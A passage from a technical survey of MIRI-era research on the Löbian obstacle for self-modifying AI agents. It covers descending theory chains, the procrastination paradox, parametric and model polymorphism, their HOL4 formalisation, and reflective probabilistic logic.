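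If T−0 proves 0 = 1, its proof contains a first false line. The rules of inference preserve truth and the axioms of PA are true, so that line must be one of the added axioms. An axiom of the form "if ψ(0), then if T−1 proves φ, then φ" is false only when ψ(0) is true, T−1 proves φ, and φ is false. So T−1 proves something false. The same argument applied to T−1's proof shows that ψ(1) is true and T−2 proves something false. By induction, ψ(n) is true for every n, so ZF is consistent.

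PA* therefore proves that if T−0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. Suppose T−0 is inconsistent. Then there is a T−0 proof of 0 = 1, which PA* can check, so PA* proves that ZF is consistent. But ZF can define truth in arithmetic and prove everything PA* proves about arithmetic, so ZF would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, would be inconsistent. So T−0 is consistent if ZF is.

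### What T−0 gets wrong

The consistency of T−0 depends on that of ZF, yet T−0 proves that ZF is inconsistent. The derivation uses Löb's theorem again. Let C be the statement that ZF is consistent, which implies ψ(n) for every n. Let F be the statement that every T−n proves ¬C.

1. Suppose PA proves F. Every T−n contains PA, so every T−n proves that T−(n+1) proves ¬C.
2. T−n has the axiom "if ψ(n), then if T−(n+1) proves ¬C, then ¬C". Together with step 1, this gives "if ψ(n), then ¬C".
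3. C implies ψ(n), so T−n proves "if C, then ¬C", which is equivalent to ¬C.
4. This holds for every n. So if PA proves F, then F.
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, PA proves F.
6. The supposition in step 1 is now a fact, and steps 2 and 3 show that every T−n proves ¬C.

Like PA with □⊥ added, T−0 is therefore consistent but proves something false. Every consistent theory has a model, which is a structure in which all its axioms are true. In any model of T−0, some element codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, none of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on codes such a proof, so every model of T−0 must also contain elements that come after all of them. Such models are called nonstandard.

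The false belief can affect what an agent does. Suppose a reward depends on running a program that eventually halts. An agent using T−0 can prove that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will halt, so it can approve that program and then wait forever.

### The button that nobody presses

Another choice of ψ would not have helped. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if every theory in an infinite sequence contains PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. An earlier argument covered only T−0. After doubts arose about one of its premises, Armstrong and Fallenstein found the general proof, according to Yudkowsky.

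The theorem gets its name from an example with a button. At each step n in an infinite sequence of time steps, there is one agent, which reasons in the theory T−n. The goal is for some agent to press the button. Each agent presses it unless its theory proves that a later agent will.

Agent n reasons that agent n+1 will either press the button or leave it alone. Agent n+1 will leave it alone only if T−(n+1) proves that some later agent presses it, and T−n proves that T−(n+1) is sound. Either way, T−n proves that some agent after n presses the button, so agent n leaves it alone. The same argument applies to every agent, so nobody ever presses it.

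Every T−n has therefore proved a false statement. The argument uses only the fact that T−n proves T−(n+1) sound, so it applies to any other sequence of this kind. In the nonstandard models of T−0 the button is pressed, but only at or after the step whose number codes a contradiction in ZF, and no ordinary step has such a number. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the flaw to the same feature, a sequence of logical systems in which each proves the next one sound.

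An agent hampered by the Löbian obstacle refuses to build a successor that would have achieved its goal. The button agents readily approve their successors and are certain that the button will be pressed, yet none of them ever presses it. Unsound trust is as bad as missing trust here, and harder to notice, because at any given step a later agent might still press the button.

One reader of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the problem hard to take seriously, because many systems of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and such situations seem unlikely to arise. A designer could also make the reward shrink with every step of delay, so that an agent has a reason to press the button without waiting. But the theories would still prove the false statement about these imagined agents, and an agent that uses such a theory could prove another falsehood that does matter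 to it.

The theorem also requires the sequence to be definable in arithmetic, as an early reader of Yudkowsky's note pointed out. This doesn't restrict a machine, which needs a program to determine which theory comes next. Logicians have since studied sequences that no program can list. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from a result much like the procrastination theorem, that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. A 2-consistent theory proves no false statement of the form "there is an n such that for every m, ...", where a finite check settles what follows for any given n and m. "Some agent presses the button" has this form, because it means that at some step n, no number m codes the proof that would have let the agent leave the button alone.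 For sequences that no program can list, Łełyk and Walsh show that whether one exists depends on how hard the sequence is to define and on how strong a form of consistency the theories have to prove.

### A sound chain that supports fewer goals

An infinite chain of theories can be sound if each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Paul Christiano on such a chain. Each theory Cn in the sequence C0, C1, C2, ... consists of PA and one more axiom, "if ψ(n), then C(n+1) is consistent", where ψ now refers to ZFC.

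Fallenstein's proof that C0 is consistent begins inside ZFC by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Cn adds nothing and Cn proves exactly what PA does. C(n−1) is then equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA. Repeating this step shows that C0 is equivalent to PA plus finitely many consistency statements, and ZFC proves all such theories consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, C0 is consistent, or equivalently that if C0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If C0 were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which a consistent theory cannot do.

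The other theories are consistent too. If C1 were inconsistent, C0 would prove this by a finite check. But C0 also proves that C1 is consistent, so C0 would itself be inconsistent. The same argument applies at each later step. Every added axiom is therefore true and the whole chain is sound, whereas no chain with full soundness schemas can be.

C0 proves that C1 is consistent, so it can accept every Π1 statement that C1 proves. A Π1 statement has the form "for every m, ...", where a finite check settles each case. If such a statement is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can check that it is one. So if C1 proved a false Π1 statement, it would also prove the negation and be inconsistent.

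Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", which means that at every time t the world still exists. This goal is Π1 if a bounded calculation can settle whether the world has survived until t. "Somebody presses the button" is not Π1, and an agent in this chain cannot use its successor's proof of it to justify waiting.

The theories do lose something at each step, because Cn proves that C(n+1) is consistent and C(n+1) cannot prove this itself. Fallenstein argued that the loss is bounded in terms of the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength. This ordinal never rises along the chain, because Cn proves everything that C(n+1) does, and it cannot keep falling forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA, but had not had time to check.

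### One theory with an unknown number in it

Parametric polymorphism, Fallenstein's construction from 2012, lets every generation use the same theory. Add the symbol κ to the language of PA, with no axiom that fixes which number it names. The theory Tκ consists of PA and, for every formula φ(x), the axiom

"if κ > 0, then for every x, if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) with κ−1 in place of κ".

The axioms of Tκ refer to proofs in Tκ itself, just as those of the inconsistent theory U did in the account of Löb's theorem. The condition κ > 0 and the change from κ to κ−1 keep Tκ consistent. Its axioms are true whatever number κ names, which can be proved by induction on that number.

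When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so all the new axioms are true. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. The rules of proof preserve truth, so every theorem of Tκ is also true when κ is n. Changing κ to n+1 does not change what Tκ proves, because proofs treat κ only as a symbol. So if Tκ proves φ, then φ is true with n in place of κ. Since n is now κ−1, this is what the new axioms require, so they are true when κ is n+1.

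For a statement that does not mention κ, such as Goldbach's conjecture G, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then □G → G". Löb's theorem would apply if Tκ could prove κ > 0, since the condition would then drop out. Tκ cannot prove this, because its axioms are also true when κ is 0. Adding κ > 0 to the axioms of the theory that Tκ refers to would not solve the problem, because the result would be as inconsistent as U.

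The agents use κ as a horizon. In the register example, the system counts as safe until step m if nobody has written a wrong pair by then. An agent at step t may take an action only if Tκ proves that, if the agent takes it, the system is safe until step t+κ. At step t, A1 considers building A0, which will act at step t+1.

- **A0's proof.** A0 will take an action only if Tκ has proved that the action keeps the system safe until step (t+1)+κ.
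- **If κ > 0.** The axioms of Tκ let A1 conclude that the system is safe until step (t+1)+(κ−1), which is t+κ. A1 needed exactly this.
- **If κ = 0.** A1 has to show only that the system is safe until step t, the present, and can see that nobody has written a wrong pair yet.

A1 therefore proves, without determining the value of κ, that building A0 keeps the system safe until t+κ. The move from κ to κ−1 shortens the guarantee by one step, but A0 acts one step later, so its guarantee still ends at t+κ. A0 can approve its own successor by the same argument, and no generation needs a weaker theory than the one before.

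Someone outside the system can draw a stronger conclusion than the agents can. The theorems of Tκ are true for every value of κ, so an action that Tκ proves safe until t+κ is safe for any finite number of steps.

The agents cannot reason this way about κ. An agent that believes Tκ must treat κ as a definite number that affects whether its proofs are any good, and it cannot rule out that κ is 0, in which case its proofs guarantee nothing beyond the present moment. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found this an odd state of mind. It was unclear what κ would mean to a rational agent, or what it would mean for an agent to really believe Tκ, so they presented the construction only as another way to show that indefinite tiling is possible.

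The horizon also limits the goals that agents can pursue. If the agents had to show that somebody presses the button by step t+κ, the case κ = 0 would require the agent to press it at step t, so the procrastination paradox would not arise. But the same requirement would also rule out a good plan that needs ten steps to reach its goal.

### Strength that drains away through κ

At the December workshop, Fallenstein also examined how parametric polymorphism affects the strength of successive agents. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the resulting note as "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism". One way strength can decrease follows directly from the axioms of Tκ.

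Without assumptions about κ, Tκ, the theory all the agents share, proves no more ordinary arithmetic than PA does. If one adds κ = 0 to PA, all the new axioms of Tκ follow, because their condition is false. So any theorem of Tκ is a theorem of PA with κ = 0 added, and if it does not mention κ, it is a theorem of PA alone.

A designer who wants a stronger agent could let it assume that κ is large. An agent that assumes κ > 0 can prove that Tκ is consistent, and therefore that PA is consistent. An agent that assumes κ > 1 can prove that Tκ plus the assumption κ > 0 is consistent, and so on. Each higher lower bound on κ adds strength, much as each further soundness schema does in T+1, T+2 and T+3.

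Suppose A0 may assume κ > 5. When A0 proves φ, Tκ proves "if κ > 5, then φ". For A1, the axioms of Tκ change κ to κ−1, so the assumption becomes κ−1 > 5, or κ > 6. A1 can therefore rely on A0's proofs only if A1 itself assumes κ > 6, and in general each agent can approve only successors that assume less than it does. A line that starts from κ > 1,000,000 uses up the assumption after a million generations, just as the agents that started from T+1,000,000 used up their soundness schemas, leaving later agents with only the arithmetic of PA. When the goal is to stay safe until t+κ, the clock makes up for the change to κ−1, but nothing makes up for it when the assumption is about how large κ is.

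Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents make no such assumption, so their strength stays constant. In Marcello's sequence, each theory is stronger than the next, because T−n proves every theorem of T−(n+1) and also that T−(n+1) is consistent.

### The three constructions against the desiderata

| Desideratum | Herreshoff's T−n | Fallenstein's consistency chain | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
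| Indefinitely tiling trust | Yes, but every theory is unsound | Yes, for Π1 goals such as avoiding a disaster | Yes, for staying safe until t+κ |
| Reflective trust (acting on the knowledge that one could prove φ) | No, except where a later theory proves φ | No, except where a later theory proves φ and φ is Π1 | In part: if κ > 0, and with κ−1 for κ |
| Naturalistic trust (acting on an assistant's proofs) | If the assistant uses a later theory | If the assistant uses a later theory and the result is Π1 | In part: if κ > 0, and with κ−1 for κ |
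| Coherent quantified belief | No | No | No |

The bottom row follows from Weaver's proof, which covers all three constructions. Parametric polymorphism comes closest in the middle rows, because an agent can use the fact that its own theory proves φ, whereas an agent in either chain can use a proof only if it came from further down. But the polymorphic agent's conclusion depends on the condition κ > 0, which it can never discharge.

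Model polymorphism, a later variant, replaces the unknown number κ with a hierarchy of set-theoretic models. Another line of work gives up certainty and lets agents assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities.

### Willard's self-verifying theories

All these constructions keep PA and weaken the trust. The logician Dan Willard had done the reverse in a series of papers on theories that prove their own consistency. He added to a theory an axiom that the whole theory, including this axiom, is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, such an axiom makes ordinary theories inconsistent, but Willard found theories weak enough to remain consistent.

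PA proves that every number has a successor and that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's theories do not prove all of this. Some prove that sums always exist but not that products do, and they can prove their own consistency only for semantic tableaux, a restricted method of proof. Others replace addition and multiplication with other operations and lack even an axiom that every number has a successor. Several of these can prove their own consistency for the ordinary method of proof. Löb's theorem depends on conditions P2 and P3, which involve turning given proofs into longer ones with much larger code numbers. A theory that cannot prove that these larger numbers exist does not satisfy the conditions, so Löb's argument fails.

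Some of Willard's theories are strong enough to prove all of PA's Π1 theorems, suitably translated. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not use them for their agents, which needed at least the arithmetic of PA. The agents also needed their successors' theorems to be true, and a theory that proves its own consistency does not thereby prove its soundness. An agent reasoning in one of the theories without multiplication could not even prove that a program for multiplying any two numbers always produces an answer.

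## Model polymorphism and its implementation in a theorem prover, 2014–2015

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents know their environment completely from the start. An agent with sensors learns and acts on things that its parent did not know when approving the design. When MIRI's researchers turned to such agents in 2014, their work moved from arithmetic into set theory.

### Agents that observe before they act

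*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) starts from a framework by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that treats an agent as part of its environment. Future versions of the agent are then part of the environment too, and the agent has to convince itself that they will behave well.

In the simplified model, an agent makes one observation o and takes one action a. A function EU(o, a) gives the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. The agent has only a definition of EU in the language of set theory and never calculates its values. That definition contains nearly everything the agent knows about the world.

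The agent has a fallback policy, which assigns a default action, such as doing nothing, to each observation. It also has a suggester, which may be clever but is not fully trusted. The suggester proposes another action together with a proof, in a theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it is not. If the theorems of T are true, the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback policy.

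Suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same two parts. Because the parent does not know what the successor will observe, it must show that, for every observation o′, the successor's choice is at least as good as the successor's own default. This is obvious if the successor takes the default. If the successor takes a suggested action a′, it has checked a proof in T that a′ is at least as good, and the parent again needs the step from "T proves it" to "it is true", this time for all o′ and a′ together. By Löb's theorem, T proves this instance of its soundness schema only if it already proves that every action is at least as good as the default after every observation, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

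Fallenstein and Soares also found an advantage in the failure. An agent might have the goal that somebody presses a button, and press it now by default. If its theory is ZFC, it cannot justify leaving the job to its successor, so it presses the button. They described the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and warned that any solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

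Their own partial solution used the chain of sound theories that Fallenstein had described in 2013, in which each theory can accept the next one's Π1 theorems. Comparisons of expected utilities are not usually Π1, so they split utility into amounts received at successive time steps, each between 0 and 1, and multiplied these by discount factors with a finite sum. Action a is then at least as good as the default if and only if, for every pair of times t and t′, the discounted utility from a up to t, plus the most that a could yield afterwards, is at least the discounted utility from the default up to t′. If the utilities and discount factors are computable fractions, a finite calculation settles each pair, so the claim is Π1. An agent can therefore approve an endless line of successors that maximise discounted utility, provided it can compute what happens in its environment.

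The same technique did not work for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than keeping its current code. If it keeps its current code, it will continue to act on proofs in T, and it cannot rule out that T is inconsistent. An inconsistent T proves every statement, so the suggester might happen to offer a proof in favour of the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

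### One more large set for each generation

The parent in this model needs only one instance of the soundness schema, because the designers fixed in advance the kind of statement a successor must prove. A parent that cannot foresee which facts its successor's observations will make relevant would want the general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. To state this in one sentence, the parent needs a definition of truth that covers every statement in its language. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own language.

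Set theory can, however, define truth inside a particular set. Suppose a set M satisfies all the axioms of set theory when "every set" is read as "every member of M". Set theory can prove that anything that follows from the axioms is then true in M. A parent that assumes such an M exists can argue that its successor's theorems are true in M, and that statements about the successor's sensors and actions mean the same in M as they do outside it.

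By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC cannot prove that any such M exists, so the parent needs a further axiom, usually that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. A cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible if it is uncountable, every set smaller than κ has a power set (the set of all its subsets) smaller than κ, and any union of fewer than κ such sets is also smaller than κ.

A parent that assumes one inaccessible cardinal can trust a successor that assumes none. If the successor also assumes one so that it can build its own successor, the parent must assume two. Each generation therefore assumes one fewer inaccessible cardinal than its parent, just as each generation of T+n agents had one fewer soundness schema.

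### Proofs that hold for any number of large sets

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, January 2015) examines how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. It includes model polymorphism, a way around the descent. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, then a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, gave model polymorphism an exact form that a computer can check in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015).

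Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with any new version, including one with a different rule for accepting replacements.

- **Safe(t, v)** means that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely for t updates.
- **LCA(t, X)** measures how many large sets are stacked inside X. LCA(0, X) means only that X is at least as large as a fixed infinite set, the basic objects of the logic. LCA(t+1, X) means that X has strongly inaccessible size and contains a smaller subset Y for which LCA(t, Y) holds.

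So LCA(3, X) means that X is the largest of three nested inaccessibles. The system installs a new version v only if it receives a proof of

"for every t, if LCA(t, X), then Safe(t, v)".

The central theorem is that if this statement has a proof, then

for every t, if LCA(t+1, X), then Safe(t, v).

The conclusion requires one more inaccessible cardinal than the statement that was proved, which is how the theorem avoids conflict with Löb's theorem. The proof builds a model for each t. If LCA(t+1, X) holds, there is a model of the logic in which LCA(t, X) is true. The proved statement is true in every model, so Safe(t, v) is true in that model, and therefore true outside it. Each t may require a slightly different model, which Fallenstein and Kumar give as roughly the reason for the name "model polymorphism".

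The designers can now verify the first version, v0, by considering two cases.

1. **t = 0.** They check directly that v0 behaves safely until it first replaces itself. This needs no large sets.
2. **t+1.** Assume LCA(t+1, X). Version v0 is safe for t+1 updates if every version it would install is safe for t updates. It installs only versions that come with the required proof, and the theorem turns that proof into Safe(t, v).

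Together the cases give "for every t, if LCA(t, X), then Safe(t, v0)", which is the statement that v0 requires of its replacements, so v0 would pass its own test. The same argument, with the same theorem, can produce the proof that v0 requires for a new version. The theorem uses up one inaccessible cardinal, but the replacement has one fewer update to go through, so no version needs a weaker logic than the one before.

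Parametric polymorphism relies on a similar cancellation, but there the unknown number κ is part of the agents' theory. Model polymorphism puts the number into the statement to be proved, as an ordinary variable t, and leaves the logic unchanged. The agents therefore need no beliefs about a number whose value they can never learn.

Model polymorphism requires the designers to make stronger assumptions. Tκ adds no risk beyond PA, whereas the argument about v0 proves model polymorphism safe for t updates only if there are t nested inaccessibles. To conclude that it is safe for any number of updates, the designers need an X for which LCA(t, X) holds for every t. One inaccessible with infinitely many others below it would be enough. Fallenstein and Kumar point to a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption that set theorists commonly study, and the measurable cardinals that Koskensilta accepts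 are larger still. The agents themselves must not use the designers' assumption in their proofs, because a parent would then need an even stronger one to approve them.

A proof must hold for every t, including t = 0, so the agents can prove a fact that does not involve t only if it follows without inaccessible cardinals. The agents keep the full strength of the underlying logic from one generation to the next, but the large cardinals don't help them prove statements such as Goldbach's conjecture. Goals are limited in the same way as under parametric polymorphism.

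### A logic with a copy of itself inside

Fallenstein and Kumar carried this out in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), where variables can stand for functions and sets as well as individual objects. Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens had already defined inside HOL4 what it means for a statement to have a proof in HOL, and had shown that every statement with such a proof is true in all models of HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar call the logic they work in "outer HOL" and its formal copy "inner HOL".

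The earlier result was not enough, because a statement can be true in a model but false outside it. PA with □⊥ added, for instance, has models in which PA is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Kumar needed a model in which each inner statement has the same meaning as the outer statement it copies. They defined a function that maps each outer object to its own counterpart in the model, and wrote a program that proves the correspondence for one statement at a time, starting with the statement's smallest parts and working upwards. Given "x + 1", for example, the program proves that the value of its inner copy is the counterpart of x + 1. This took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script.

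MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that they did this work because Fallenstein thought that researchers who worked only on the mathematics might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The most important difficulty that the earlier theory had not made obvious came from a feature of HOL, also called polymorphism, that lets a single symbol apply to objects of many different types. The model has to interpret the symbol correctly for each of infinitely many types. The program handles only the finitely many cases that occur in the statement at hand, and it labels the symbol's counterpart in each case with its type so that the cases cannot be confused.

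The basic result is a reflection theorem. Assuming a large enough strongly inaccessible cardinal, if φ has a proof in inner HOL, then φ is true. The program can produce this theorem for almost any statement φ, even a false one, in which case the theorem amounts to a proof that HOL does not prove φ. However, φ may not mention the type from which the model is built. This rules out the obvious way of repeating the theorem, putting the inaccessible cardinal into φ as an assumption, because the type would then have to be larger than itself. Model polymorphism gets around the restriction, and Fallenstein and Kumar proved its central theorem in HOL4 for any property Safe(t, v) that mentions no unspecified types.

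Stuart Allen and colleagues had earlier given the Nuprl prover a rule that infers φ from "φ has a proof", but each use of the rule carries a level and may rely only on proofs from lower levels, which repeats the descent through T+n. Milawa, another earlier prover, can replace its own proof checker if it receives a proof that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would not. This avoids the need to prove the new checker sound, but it also excludes checkers with a stronger logic. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested an extensible version of HOL that would instead require a proof that the new checker is sound, but left this to future work.

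### The agents that did not get built

The operating system in the 2015 paper is only an illustration. Safe is a placeholder, and no program in the HOL4 development replaces itself. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to apply the theorem to a working self-modifying system next, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave them a grant to continue. In slides for the institute, Kumar (2017) called proofs about AI systems premature because nobody yet had clear specifications to prove. He thought formal methods could already help researchers understand how an agent reasons about a more powerful one.

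Kumar's team chose Botworld as the setting. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules, that Soares and Fallenstein had written as a toy environment for self-modifying agents. When MIRI released the program, it explained that the standard model, in which an agent exchanges signals with a separate environment, suits such agents badly because they are part of the world they act on. According to *Exploring Botworld*, MIRI used the program to test formalisms on awkward cases and to look for the smallest example in which each one fails. Every detail of an agent that used model polymorphism in Botworld would have been open to checking.

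The team did not finish such an agent. Kumar, by then at DeepMind, told Creighton for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019) that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in a HOL prover had been a massive undertaking. He said the team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better sense of what a prototype would require. The theorem about self-replacing systems is still valid, but nobody has used it to verify such a system.

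Later provers did not take it up either. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes Candle, a version of the HOL Light prover that its developers, including Kumar, have proved sound down to the machine code. The page lists Kumar's earlier formalisation of HOL among the work that led to Candle, but not the reflection paper. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach (2020), in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, likewise extended the formalisation by Kumar and his colleagues to a version of HOL in which one symbol can have several definitions.

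The only project that appears to build on the reflection work is emberian's *svenvs*, which is undated and self-published. It describes a system in which an untrusted AI may change its own program, or the proof checker that guards it, only by supplying a proof that the change is safe. Making the checker faster without strengthening its logic does not run into Löb's theorem, but replacing it with a checker for a stronger logic does, and the project relies on an unproved assumption for that case. The developer expects to derive the assumption from Fallenstein and Kumar's definition of LCA, and blames a lack of processing power and memory for not having done so.

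## Probabilities that refer to themselves, and reflective oracles, 2012–2015

Model polymorphism still requires certainty, which it achieves by assuming large cardinals. Paul Christiano had earlier proposed that a system keep its theory and give up certainty instead. Such a system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those same probabilities. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), which announces a talk he gave at Harvard, credits him with the idea and a series of MIRI workshops with developing it.

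### Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem, which kept the set-theoretic agents from stating outright that their successors' theorems are true, has a short proof. Suppose a consistent theory T had a formula True(x) and proved True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every φ. Gödel numbering lets us construct a sentence G, the formal version of "this sentence is false", for which T proves G ↔ ¬True(⌜G⌝). But T also proves True(⌜G⌝) ↔ G, so it proves G ↔ ¬G, a contradiction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states the theorem as the claim that, in any model of PA, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the Gödel numbers of the sentences true in that model.

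"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" sets out the approach of Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz. They discuss the standard responses to Tarski in passages reprinted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The most popular response is to build a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth for the one below, but for an agent this leads back to the descent through T+n. Another is to treat sentences like G as neither true nor false. They objected that such a language cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and that nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. Many of the properties that interest anyone who cares about self-reference would be undefined.

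Switching to probabilities is not enough by itself. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that no formula of arithmetic defines a function that gives every true arithmetical statement probability 1 and every false one probability 0. If one did, "x has probability above one half" would define arithmetical truth, which no formula of arithmetic can do. Christiano and his colleagues added a new symbol for probability to the language and allowed the system to be slightly unsure of its own probabilities.

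### A system that almost knows its own probabilities

Let Pr(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to φ. The assignment must be coherent, which means that anything the theory proves gets probability 1, equivalent statements get equal probabilities, and Pr(φ) = Pr(φ and ψ) + Pr(φ and not ψ). The language also contains a symbol for Pr, so the system can assign a probability to a sentence such as "Pr(⌜φ⌝) < 0.5". The reflection principle connects the actual probabilities to what the system believes about them:

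> If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1, for every statement φ and all fractions a and b.

If the system assigns Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.87, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that the conjecture's probability lies between 0.86 and 0.88. The same holds for any open interval containing 0.87, however narrow.

Now let G be the sentence "you assign me a probability less than 30%", so that G ↔ Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.3.

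- **Pr(G) below 0.3.** The system is certain that its probability for G is below 0.3. That is what G expresses, so Pr(G) = 1, a contradiction.
- **Pr(G) above 0.3.** The system is certain that its probability for G is above 0.3, so it is certain that G is false and Pr(G) = 0, again a contradiction.
- **Pr(G) exactly 0.3.** The system is certain that the value lies between 0.29 and 0.31, or in any narrower interval around 0.3, but none of these intervals settles whether it is below 0.3. The system gives 30 per cent to its being just below and 70 per cent to its being 0.3 or more. This is consistent.

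If the system knew its probabilities exactly, the last case would fail too, since it would be certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) is 0.3 and therefore that G is false.

The slight uncertainty limits how far the system can defer to itself. If we suppose that it gives G a probability below 30 per cent, then G has probability 1 on that supposition, because the supposition is G itself. Full deference would require that probability to be below 30 per cent.

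Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* extends to probability a method that the philosopher Saul Kripke devised for truth. Its limitation is different. For some self-referential sentences, its language can express only a range for the probability, in the extreme case the whole range from 0 to 1.

### The fixed-point proof

The proof that a reflective assignment exists starts with any coherent assignment Q. An assignment R is well informed about Q if R gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b" whenever a < Q(φ) < b. A reflective assignment is one that is well informed about itself.

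For the 30 per cent sentence, R(G) must be 1 if Q(G) is below 0.3 and 0 if Q(G) is above it. At exactly 0.3, R(G) can be anything from 0 to 1. The graph of R(G) against Q(G) is therefore a step with a vertical side at 0.3, which the diagonal line R(G) = Q(G) crosses at a height of 0.3. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing for all sentences at once if four conditions hold.

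1. The coherent assignments form a compact, convex set. Convex means that a weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent, and compactness ensures that limits do not fall outside the set.
2. Every Q has at least one R that is well informed about it. Take a model of the theory, let the symbol for Pr stand for Q there, and let R give probability 1 to whatever is then true.
3. If two assignments are well informed about Q, so is any average of them, since both are certain of the same facts about Q.
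4. Suppose Q₁, Q₂, ... approach Q, while R₁, R₂, ... approach R, and each Rₙ is well informed about Qₙ. Then R is well informed about Q. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Qₙ(φ) from some point on, so those Rₙ are certain of it, and R is too.

The proof needs open intervals for the last condition. If the intervals included their endpoints, Q(φ) could equal a while every Qₙ(φ) was slightly below a, and the Rₙ would then put no constraint on R at a.

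Kakutani's theorem provides no way to find the assignment, and no program can compute one. If a program could, it could also go through the statements of PA in order, keeping either each statement or its negation, whichever still had positive probability together with those already kept. This would produce a consistent theory that contains PA, settles every question and has axioms a program can list, which Gödel's work rules out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave the first computable versions, using an algorithm that gradually improves its probabilities. The 2013 theorem also covered only beliefs, with no rule for choosing actions, and nobody built a tiling agent on it that year.

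### Certain of every case, and certain that the rule fails

Let H be the sentence "my probability is less than 1". If Pr(H) were less than 1, the system would be certain of that and would therefore give H probability 1, which is a contradiction. So Pr(H) = 1, and the system is certain that its probability for H is less than 1. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that this probability is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every other fraction less than 1. No ordinary number is less than 1 but above every fraction less than 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* reports that Fallenstein concluded from this argument that every coherent, reflective assignment gives probability zero to theories in which the numbers are the ordinary ones.

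The theories T−n in Herreshoff's tower also had only nonstandard models, and the consequence here is similar. For each n, the system is certain that Pr(⌜H⌝) is above 1 − 1/n. But the statement that this holds for every n amounts to Pr(⌜H⌝) being at least 1, which is the negation of H and has probability 0. As in the tower, the system's belief about the general statement therefore conflicts with its beliefs about the individual cases.

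The proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that allows an infinite list of certainties to be combined into one. The same post constructs a weighting over theories with only the ordinary numbers. This weighting satisfies a version of the reflection principle, but it is only finitely additive, so the infinite list of certainties can no longer be combined to imply an impossible number.

Fallenstein also found that the procrastination paradox returns. MIRI listed a short technical report on this, Fallenstein's "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", in May 2014. Suppose every agent uses the same reflective assignment, and agent n presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. If agent n is not certain of this, then agent n+1 is not certain that someone after it will press, because that is a stronger claim. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that agent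 n+1 lacks this certainty, so it is certain that agent n+1 will press. But then agent n is certain that a later agent will press, which contradicts the assumption. So every agent is certain that a later agent will press, and nobody presses the button.

The reflection principle above is true of the system, but the system does not itself assert it. Ideally, the system would also believe an "inner" version, which says that for every φ, a and b, if its probability for φ lies between a and b, then it is certain of this. A trusting parent would need to believe something similar about a successor of its own design. But suppose the system is certain of both the inner version and its own coherence. Then it can reason about H as follows: "If my probability for H were less than 1, I would be certain of that, and so of H, and my probability would be 1." It concludes with certainty that Pr(⌜H⌝) = 1, which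 means that H is false, so Pr(H) = 0. This contradicts the reflection principle, which forces Pr(H) = 1, as shown above.

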